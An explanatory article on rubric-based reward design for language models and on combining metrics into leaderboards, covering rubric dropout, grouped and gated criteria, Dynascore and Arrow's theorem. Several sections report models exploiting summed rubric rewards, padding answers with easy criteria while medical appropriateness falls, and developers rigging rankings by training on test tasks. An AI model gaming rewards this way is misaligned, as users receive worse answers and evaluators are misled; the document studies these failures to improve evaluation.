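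The same experiment shows the risk of relying on a single grader without a rubric. In medicine, two such graders both preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In science, one preferred it in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a builder who used only one of them would have drawn a confident conclusion that the other contradicted.

Graders without a rubric can therefore flag possible gaps in a rubric, but they should not be the standard. When they disagree with the rubric, someone should read the answers and find out what the rubric missed. Neither experiment had physicians or patients compare whole answers. A trial like Bean and colleagues', in which people used models to decide what to do, would be more convincing than either kind of automatic grading.

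### Dropping criteria and adding missing ones

Yang and colleagues propose a simple remedy, Rubric Dropout. At each training step, it randomly removes 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria, always leaving at least three. It grades all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. During training, a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as ending every answer with a bulleted summary, therefore earns credit only some of the time. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

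They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regrade them on other tests. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, in percent.

| Model size (parameters) | Medicine: full rubric | Medicine: half dropped | Science: full rubric | Science: half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
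| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The science results look fairly solid, with gains at every model size. The largest medical gain, 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, is doubtful because Yang and colleagues ran that configuration twice, and the other run averaged 23.1, slightly below the result with the full rubric. Most of the other figures come from single runs, so some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance.

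Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its best score with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In medicine, the best scores hardly changed, at 31.5 with dropout and 31.2 without. A developer who stopped training when the score peaked would therefore do about as well without dropout, but finding the peak takes regular checks by a stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much to run.

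Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 75% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of subject and model size.

However, dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. The stronger judge also graded with a rubric, so these results don't show whether dropout reduces faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

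Ryu and colleagues address those faults by adding precision to the reward. A sentence counts as precise only if it is factually correct and helps meet some criterion, and the reward is an F-score that combines this precision with the usual rubric score. Graders working without a rubric compared each trained medical model with the original model before this training. They preferred the trained model in 10.6% of comparisons when it was trained on the ordinary rubric reward, and in 68.0% when the reward included precision.

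Those graders had the same instructions as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, so they were looking for largely the brevity and accuracy that the new reward encourages. Ryu and colleagues report that the preference held under other instructions too. A gap in the rubric can still do harm, because a true and useful warning that no criterion covers counts as unnecessary and lowers the reward.

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes bad answers that get full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch them. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for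 the next best method. The sets covered subjects such as reasoning, code and chat, but none was specifically medical.

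## Adding criteria up or requiring them together

Even a rubric with no gaps can favour the wrong answer if points for easy criteria make up for missing the most important one. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, and 2 points each for listing warning signs, naming possible causes, describing hospital tests and suggesting healthier habits. An answer that does the four easier things but doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance earns 8 of the 13 points, while one that tells the user to call an ambulance and lists the warning signs earns 7.

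A test designer can instead group criteria and award a group's points only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. For example, the referral and the warning signs could form one group worth 7 points, and the other three items a second group worth 6.

| Answer | Sum | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| All four easy items, no referral | 8/13 | 6/13 |
| Referral and warning signs | 7/13 | 7/13 |
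| Referral only | 5/13 | 0 |
| Referral and everything except warning signs | 11/13 | 6/13 |

The first two answers swap ranks, but a bare instruction to call an ambulance, which may be all the user needs, now scores 0. The last answer also ties with the first, though it is clearly better. The result also depends on how the designer groups the criteria. If the referral shared a group with the possible causes instead of the warning signs, the second answer would score 0 and the first would still score 6/13.

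A heavier weight would also put the second answer ahead. With 7 points for the referral, the first answer scores 8/15, the second scores 9/15, and an answer with only the referral scores 7/15. This weighting works with four easy items, but many rubrics have twenty or thirty, which together can outweigh almost any single criterion.

### What a sum pays for

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained a small medical model, Qwen3-4B, with a weighted sum as the reward. This raised coverage, the paper's term for the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, but more than halved appropriateness, its term for the score on the physician criteria held out of training. In a repeat of the training, more than half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

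Their explanation is that a summed score rewards each criterion according to its weight, however hard it is to meet. Meeting a criterion of weight $w_i$ in a rubric of total weight $W$ adds $w_i/W$ to the score. A language model can easily include a reminder to drink water, but deciding correctly how urgent a case is takes medical reasoning that the model may not have. Training therefore tends to produce the reminders first.

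Grouping changes the rate. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model meets criterion $j$, and assume that it meets each criterion independently. If criterion $i$ is in group $k$, which has a total weight of $W_k$, the expected score rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\text{score}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

The product is the probability that the answer meets every other criterion in the group. In the chest pain example, if the model lists the warning signs 90% of the time, giving the referral adds an average of 6.3 points (7 × 0.9), compared with 5 under a sum. If the model gives the referral only 20% of the time, listing the warning signs adds an average of 1.4 points, compared with 2 under a sum. A critical criterion like the referral can lose value too. If the model hardly ever lists the warning signs, training rewards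 the referral only weakly.

### ProRubric

ProRubric, a method from the same researchers, groups the criteria and also rewrites them. A language model sorts a checklist into two to five groups and turns each group into a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that makes the answer fail that group whatever else it contains. The judge gives the answer a single yes or no on each paragraph, and each group carries the combined weight of its criteria.

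One user in the training data has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the 32 criteria for this question into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the examination and tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer fails the first group if, for example, it presents the situation as non-urgent.

ProRubric still adds the groups up, so a model can make up for failing one group by passing others. This is harder than under a plain sum because the model has to complete whole groups. An answer that failed only the emergency group would earn 174 of 233 points, or 75%, while one that passed only that group would earn 25%.

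Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical cases and measured how each reward changed, in points out of 100. The reward in the middle column uses ProRubric's groups but keeps the original wording of every criterion.

| Edit | Sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
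| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping stops an answer from earning points just for mentioning names, and the failure clauses lower the score of an answer that includes a needless test. Neither does much about the fault in the chest pain example, since deleting the key advice lowers the score by at most 2.2 points under any of the three rules. The formula suggests a reason. If an answer already fails most of its groups, missing one more criterion in a failed group doesn't lower its score any further.

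### Which changes helped

The researchers then trained the model again with one thing changed at a time. All the trained scores below are averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
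| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall grade, same wording | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Regrouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric recovered slightly more and had the highest coverage, but remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. Its lead over plain regrouping is uncertain because the ranges across three runs overlap (34.5 to 39.8 for ProRubric and 31.9 to 38.8 for plain regrouping).

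Strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3. Another put the whole rubric into one group and reached 36.9, but its coverage was lower, at 33.5. The training method learns from differences in reward among eight answers to the same question. With a single all-or-nothing group, all eight got the same reward about two thirds of the time, so there were no differences to learn from.

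Changing the weights made no difference, although it was enough in the chest pain example. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the total. If all criteria had started with similar weights, tripling would have raised the critical share of the available points to only about 38%, so most of the reward would still have come from the other criteria.

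The control for length is less convincing. Halving the limit made the answers 42% shorter without restoring appropriateness, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Some other runs penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. With a strong penalty, the model trained on the sum wrote about 4,100 characters and kept an appropriateness of 49.3, but its coverage reached only 28.4. With a weaker penalty, ProRubric kept an appropriateness of 48.0 and reached a coverage of 30.5, while the model trained on the sum scored 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage. The combining rule therefore mattered most when a drift penalty also constrained the model, and the ProRubric answers in that comparison were less than half as long.

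In another control, the researchers trained the model to imitate good example answers instead of rewarding it by rubric score. Each example had the highest rubric score of six candidate answers. The trained model reached an appropriateness of 66.3, well above the untrained model, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Using the rubric once to choose among finished answers evidently avoided the harm done by hundreds of steps of training with it as the reward. However, imitation lowered the score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

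Judge models did all this grading. The main one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.62, slightly below the physicians' average of 0.65. Under a judge related to the one used in training, the sum also lowered appropriateness, but by only 8.2 points instead of 28.1. A third judge gave plain regrouping 22.4, ProRubric 20.3 and the sum 14.4. The advantage of grouping over a sum holds across judges, but the size of the harm from summing depends heavily on the judge.

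### Where the effect is smaller

To compare medicine with other subjects, the researchers used four general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table gives the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

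Training on the sum of the criteria improved writing, and the researchers can't yet explain why. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most about 3 points, as did rewriting them one by one without regrouping. ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5 points. Science rubrics are also shorter, with 7.5 criteria per question against 27 to 32 in the other subjects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's structure.

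Requiring criteria together can also be the wrong choice. On a test that rewards thorough surveys of research, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the model using the sum scored 62.9, because ProRubric's answers sometimes left out rare methods that the other model listed. Adding up points for each item is fine for a user who wants every method listed.

### One grade with the list in view

The simplest alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one grade. In medicine, this matched ProRubric without regrouping or rewriting. With a model twice the size, it scored 47.6 on appropriateness, compared with ProRubric's 45.8. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results this way.

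A judge that grades the whole answer can notice that the advice to call an ambulance comes after two pages about diet, a problem that may not be covered by any single criterion. But nobody can trace the overall grade to particular criteria. A developer could train with the overall grade and test with a separate verdict on each criterion, so that builders still have the individual results they need.

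### Gates for essential criteria

A gate gives an answer the sum of its criterion scores only if the answer meets a set condition. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. They label each criterion essential or additional. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets zero reward. Any other answer gets the weighted sum.

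With the referral as the only essential criterion, the four chest pain answers would score 0, 7/13, 5/13 and 11/13. This ranks all four sensibly and still gives credit for the referral alone. The gate depends on a reliable judge, though, because an answer scores zero if the judge overlooks its referral. If every answer the model tries omits the referral, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

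The method raised the average over 15 image benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only correct final answers. But Yu and colleagues also changed how they checked the criteria and rescaled the scores, so the gate may explain little of the gain.

### Criteria that depend on each other

Some criteria make sense only if an answer meets another one first. An answer should get little credit for citing evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only to answers that give medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model mark such links in each rubric before training. They then discount each criterion by how well the answer meets the ones it depends on:

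$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left( q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji} \right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, and $q_i$ is the discounted score. The product runs over the criteria $j$ that $i$ depends on. $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that criterion $i$ keeps if criterion $j$ fails: 0.6 for a weak link, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if criterion $i$ doesn't apply without $j$. For example, if an answer gets 0.9 for citing evidence but 0.1 for correct facts, and the link is strong, the credit for evidence falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

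Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and averaged each model's scores across medical, writing and legal tests. The models averaged 66.4 and 66.6 with the sum, and 72.6 and 73.9 with the soft discount. A hard gate on every link did worse than the sum, at 64.0 and 64.1. HealthBench rubrics average about 11 criteria and 11 links, so under a hard gate one misjudged criterion can cancel several others. Yu and colleagues' gate applies only to essential criteria, so this result isn't evidence against it.

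Even the soft discount removes some credit that an answer deserves. In human-labelled cases, it kept about 65% of the credit for criteria whose conditions the answer met, while the hard gate kept 23%. The links also have to be meaningful. On a set of HealthBench questions, randomly placed links scored 55.8, slightly below the sum's 56.7.

Writing each condition into the criterion itself and then using a plain sum recovered about half of the gain. For example, a criterion could read "cites evidence for claims that are correct". Anyone who already has a rubric can easily make this change without altering the scoring program.

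These tests also use rubrics, so they could overlook the kind of harm that the held-out physician criteria revealed. Lv and colleagues also had people compare 250 pairs of answers without knowing which rule had produced each answer. These judges preferred the soft discount in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric and did not check facts as medical or legal experts would.

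### Equal weights with unequal effects

A weighted sum may not give each criterion the influence its weight suggests. Some judges return a graded score based on how much more probability they assign to "yes" than to "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score when answers meet it and when they don't. If two criteria have equal weights, but the gain is 20 for including a disclaimer and 2 for including a referral, the disclaimer changes the total ten times as much.

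Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it with the correct labels available. On one dataset, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

Clipping extreme scores worked better. For each set of answers, the method sorts all the scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. This raised the share from 75.3% to 77.2%. Using a stronger judge raised it to 84.9% without clipping, so builders who can afford one should probably start there.

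Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking of answers by how many criteria each one meets. By that standard, the chest pain answer that meets four easy criteria but lacks a referral should rank above the one that includes the referral and the warning signs. Their correction makes the total score reflect the number of criteria met more accurately, but it can't help if a plain count is the wrong standard.

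### Why one study found little difference

*From Structure to Validity* (October 2026) found that, with the criteria and verdicts fixed, the rule for combining the verdicts made little difference. It tested four rules, measuring how often the combined score picked the better of two answers. Accuracy was between 72.2% and 73.2% with one judge and between 71.3% and 73.3% with another.

All four rules were weighted averages that differed in their weights and in whether they first averaged within branches of a tree. Under each of them, easy points could make up for a critical failure. The result therefore agrees with the failed attempt to repair the medical sum by changing its weights. Gunjal and colleagues found something similar in training, where the HealthBench score was 38.8% without the weight labels and 37.2% with them. We can't tell from any of these results whether a gate would help.

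The same study uses a stricter rule to choose which criteria to put in a rubric. It combines their scores with an approximate minimum, so one low score pulls down the whole result.

The answers in that comparison also already existed, and no model had learned to exploit the rule. Ordinary answers that get the main decision right often meet many of the easier criteria too, so most sensible rules rank ordinary answers similarly. Using a sum as the training reward produces more answers like the first chest pain example, which the rules rank differently. Fan and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. When finished answers were compared, clipping the scores raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 93.5% to 94.4%. When the scores were used as a training reward, the model trained on clipped scores got 52.2 on a writing test, compared with 45.8 for the model trained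 on unclipped scores.

A builder choosing among finished models can therefore use almost any reasonable weights, as long as they also check the critical criteria separately. The rule needs more care when a developer trains a model on the score, and probably also when someone repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise the score.

The choice of criteria matters as well as the rule for combining them. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the harm from rubric training to missing criteria, and another medical experiment partly supports this. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric: whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the user. When criterion scores were summed, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as large a gain as from regrouping. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the new criterion is almost the same as the physician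 criteria used in the test. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, still 11 points below the untrained model.

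## Ranking models on several metrics at once

People who choose a model usually care about more than the quality of its answers. A model that takes ten seconds to reply may suit someone who summarises reports overnight, but not someone who runs a telephone service. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe such differences in terms of utility, the economic term for the benefit that a particular person gets from a product. They want users to apply their own weights to the metrics.

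They argue that a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test score, is a poor guide to how useful a model is to most people. It usually ignores the cost of running a model, and it rewards developers only for gains that improve a model's rank. Suppose a simple model scores 78%, a slightly larger one 81% and a very large one 92%. Many people would welcome a small, fast model that scores 85%, but a developer who wants to top the leaderboard has no reason to build it.

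Figures for size, speed and energy use would help, but users would still have to weigh them against each other to choose a model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking a group of users what they would pay for an improvement, such as cutting a delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds. A ranking based on average preferences can still fail a large minority. If 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, models that give brief answers may fill all the top places. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) applies voting theory to this problem, on the principle that the outcome should fairly represent any large group with shared preferences.

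### Exchange rates between metrics

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a leaderboard that users can re-rank. It runs every model on the same hardware and measures performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Fairness is the share of answers that stay the same when someone changes a name or a gendered word in the input, and robustness is the share that stay the same when someone adds spelling mistakes or makes small rewordings.

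Nobody can add gigabytes to percentage points, so Ma and colleagues convert every metric into points of performance. They sort the $n$ models by performance, divide the difference in metric $M$ between each neighbouring pair by their difference in performance, and take the mean. This exchange rate, $r_M$, then goes into the total, which they call the Dynascore:

$$r_M = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M_i - M_{i+1}}{\text{perf}_i - \text{perf}_{i+1}}\right|, \qquad \text{Dynascore} = \sum_M w_M \, \frac{M}{r_M}$$

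The weights $w_M$ add up to 1. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest equally. Memory is scored as the amount saved out of 16 GB, so that a higher value is always better.

In a hypothetical example, model A is 90% accurate and saves 4 GB of memory, while model B is 85% accurate and saves 14 GB. Dividing the 10 GB difference by the 5-point difference gives a rate of 2 GB per point, so A's memory saving is worth 2 points and B's is worth 7. Model A then ranks higher for users who give accuracy more weight than memory, and lower for users who give it less.

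| User | Weight on accuracy | Weight on memory | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on a large server | 0.8 | 0.2 | 72.4 | 69.4 |
| Runs it on a phone | 0.3 | 0.7 | 28.4 | 30.4 |

Suppose someone submits model C, which is 84% accurate and saves 4 GB. It is worse than B on both metrics, but it changes the exchange rate. B and C differ by 10 GB but only 1 point of accuracy, so the mean rate rises from 2 to 6 GB per point, and each gigabyte is worth a third as much. The phone user's scores become 27.5 for A and 27.1 for B, which reverses their order. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Dynascores change as models are added, and they offer the rates only as a starting point.

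Near-ties in performance can distort the rates badly. On one of the real leaderboards, ALBERT and T5 were 0.13 points apart in performance but 8.4 GB apart in memory use, a ratio of about 65 GB per point. The other five ratios were below 3, but this one raised the mean to about 12. At the default weights, T5's extra 8.4 GB lowered its score by less than 0.1 points.

An aggregate score also lets good results on some metrics make up for poor results on others. On a sentiment classification test, a program that always gives the most common answer had a Dynascore of 57.9. FastText, a small and fast classifier, had 57.4, although its performance was much better (53.3 against 35.9). The program gets full marks for fairness and robustness because its answer never changes. The weights otherwise work as intended. When Ma and colleagues moved weight to speed and memory, FastText rose from last of seven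 to third.

### A vote among the metrics

Exchange rates are hard to justify, so an evaluator might instead count the metrics on which one model beats another. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail. They use results from HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford University that includes MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table gives three models' results on MMLU's formal logic questions. Lower is better for time and length.

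| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore loses to another by two metrics to one, and no ranking agrees with all three results. These models are long outdated and serve only as an example, but the same cycle can occur with any three models and three metrics.

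The vote also ignores the size of each gap. GPT-3.5's answers are on average about a sixth of a character shorter than GPT-4's, and this difference counts as much as GPT-4's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy. Counting accuracy twice would turn GPT-4's loss to GPT-3.5 into a tie. If accuracy counted three times, the other two metrics would matter only when two models were equally accurate.

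Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched widely for them. They tried every set of three metrics out of six and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle on any of these sets. With 22 models, each subject had up to 30,800 chances to produce a cycle. In a more ordinary comparison, they used only accuracy, time and length to compare three to nine models at a time. The vote then gave a coherent ranking in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, or 81%.

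An evaluator can avoid cycles by averaging each model's rank across the metrics, since averages can always be put in order. But adding a model can then change the order of two others. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models, ahead of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude fell behind both. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects.

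### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Both problems are instances of a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about combining voters' preferences. Here the metrics take the place of voters and the models take the place of candidates. With at least two metrics and three models, no rule that works from the metrics' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
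- It always produces a coherent ranking, without cycles.
- If every metric places one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how each metric orders those two, and not on any third model.
- No single metric decides every comparison regardless of the rest.

Majority voting fails the second condition, and average rank fails the fourth. Ranking by accuracy alone, as many leaderboards do, meets the first four conditions but fails the last, because a single metric determines the whole ranking.

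The theorem covers only rules that use rankings. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that it doesn't cover an average of raw scores, because the average also uses the size of the gaps between models' scores. A model's average depends only on its own scores, so adding a third model can't reverse the order of two others, and ranking by average can't produce a cycle.

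Combining metrics into one score requires comparable scales. Suppose someone scores the formal logic results by subtracting the time in seconds from the accuracy. Qwen1.5 gets 0.49 − 0.32 = 0.17 and GPT-4 gets 0.65 − 0.49 = 0.16, so Qwen1.5 ranks higher. If accuracy is written as a percentage, GPT-4 ranks higher, by 64.5 to 48.7. Averaging raw scores makes sense only if somebody has decided how many seconds a point of accuracy is worth.

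A builder can often answer that question for one application, and a rate fixed in advance doesn't change when someone submits another model. The Dynascore lacks this advantage because it calculates its rates from the models on the leaderboard.

### Rankings that line up

Arrow's first condition may be stricter than necessary, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Majority voting works if the rankings are single-peaked. This means that the models can be arranged along a single line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The line might run from small models to large ones, with the smallest ranked highest on speed and the largest on accuracy.

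With an odd number of metrics, the argument starts with the median of the metrics' top-ranked models on the line. This model is better than any model to its left on every metric whose top-ranked model is at the median or further right, and these metrics are a majority. The same reasoning applies in reverse to models on its right. The median model therefore beats every other model, and repeating the argument without it gives the rest of the ranking.

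With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one model is never last. In the formal logic example, each model is last on one metric. On questions about human ageing, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is never last, though a different model ranks first on each of the three metrics.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 85.7 | 0.472 | 1.027 |
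| GPT-4, June 2023 | 83.4 | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2 | 0.380 | 1.013 |

The June version beats each of the others by two metrics to one, and GPT-3.5 comes second.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 83 sets of models on all 57 subjects. The table shows how often the rankings by three metrics were single-peaked, and how often majority voting gave a coherent ranking, whether or not the three rankings were single-peaked.

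| Metrics | Single-peaked | Coherent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy metrics and time or length | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One accuracy metric, time and length | 39.8% | 80.8% |

The accuracy metrics unsurprisingly agree, since they differ only in details such as whether extra text after the right answer counts as an error. So single-peakedness is most common where the metrics measure nearly the same thing and a builder least needs several. It also becomes rarer with more models. With three metrics, it held in 93% of cases with three models but in 23% with nine. Random rankings would be single-peaked in 78% of cases with three models and 0.004% with nine, so the real metrics have some structure.

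A builder needs a winner more often than a full ranking, and a winner is easier to find. Another collection compares seven classifiers on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and running time. None of the datasets had single-peaked rankings, but majority voting still gave a coherent ranking on 40 and a model that beat all the others on 61. For the other 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest taking the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing from that group by the most important metric. This shortened the list of candidates on 18 of the 19. In the formal logic example, the group contains all three models, so a builder who cares most about accuracy would choose GPT-4.

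### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Many leaderboards combine different tasks instead of different metrics, and the same difficulties arise. Zhang and Hardt measured how much a benchmark's tasks disagree and how easily its ranking changes. For $m$ models and $n$ tasks, diversity is

$$W = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

$\Sigma$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all tasks and the average of these totals. $W$ is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

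Their measure of sensitivity depends on how the benchmark combines its tasks. If the benchmark averages scores, they replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should keep their order. They then search for the mixture of changes that disturbs the overall ranking most. The table shows three of the seven benchmarks they tested this way.

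| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The last column is expressed as a share of the distance between first and last place. Across the benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of reversed pairs and 0.77 with the largest move.

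These are worst cases, in which the search could randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers. When it had to keep at least half of them, it reversed only 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM, though one model still moved by 45% of the distance. It is also debatable whether such changes are irrelevant, as Zhang and Hardt call them, because shrinking the gaps on one task has the same effect on an average as giving that task less weight.

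Some trade-off between a benchmark's diversity and the stability of its ranking is unavoidable. If one model beats another on every task, no choice of weights can reverse their order. Weights matter only for pairs of models on which the tasks disagree, and a diverse benchmark has more of these pairs. A benchmark of near-identical tasks has a stable ranking, but a builder has little reason to prefer it, since it provides hardly more information than one task would. The trade-off is therefore a better argument for looking at diverse tasks separately than for choosing similar ones.

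Other benchmarks rank models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 each have ten pairwise wins. Suppose we add a fourth model that loses to model 2 on all nine tasks and to model 1 on six. Model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, although model 1 still beats it on six of the nine tasks.

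Zhang and Hardt tested eleven win-rate benchmarks. For each one, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the remaining models that would change the order of this top group most if added. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model moved by 50% or more of the possible distance. The correlations with diversity were 0.61 and 0.50, weaker than for averages, perhaps partly because they had to estimate missing scores.

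### How easily developers can rig a ranking

A developer can also change a ranking deliberately by training a model on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to move a given model to first place. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and leaves its other scores unchanged.

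If models are ranked by a plain mean, a developer's best strategy is to train on the tasks with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 5 points over 57 subjects, or 285 points in total. If it scores 60% on its weakest subjects, raising each to 100% adds 40 points, so eight subjects are enough to overtake the leader. Under mean win rate, the same improvement counts only for the number of rivals the model overtakes on that subject, so the developer needs to improve many more subjects.

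The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model. The second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, tests reasoning and had results for 4,507 models.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The developers most tempted to cheat, though, probably have models near the top rather than at the median. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer could bring 0.98% of models to first place under the mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under the majority rule. The advantage of mean win rate over the mean is therefore smaller at the top of the ranking than for the median model, and the majority rule may do slightly better than mean win rate there.

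The analysis also covers only rigging that keeps the set of models fixed. Mean win rate depends on that set, so a developer might gain places by submitting extra models that hurt a rival. HELM's organisers originally chose mean win rate because their tests use different metrics. In 2025 they used the mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, partly because win rates depend on which models take part. The later *HELM Arabic* leaderboard (Stanford CRFM, 2025) also reports a mean score.

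Separate scores offer some protection that neither average does. Anyone who sees a model score 100% on 16 subjects and about 60% on the other 41 will suspect a problem, but its mean of 71% looks ordinary.

### Minimum levels and dominance

A builder can often choose a system without combining its metrics into one score. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) compared search systems on accuracy, speed and cost. The figures below are for a rented server with one processor. For accuracy, a query scores 100 points if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 50 if it is second, 33 if it is third and so on, and nothing if it isn't in the first ten.

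| System | Accuracy | Time per query | Cost per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.7 | 10 ms | $0.48 |
| BT-SPLADE-L | 38.0 | 46 ms | $2.15 |
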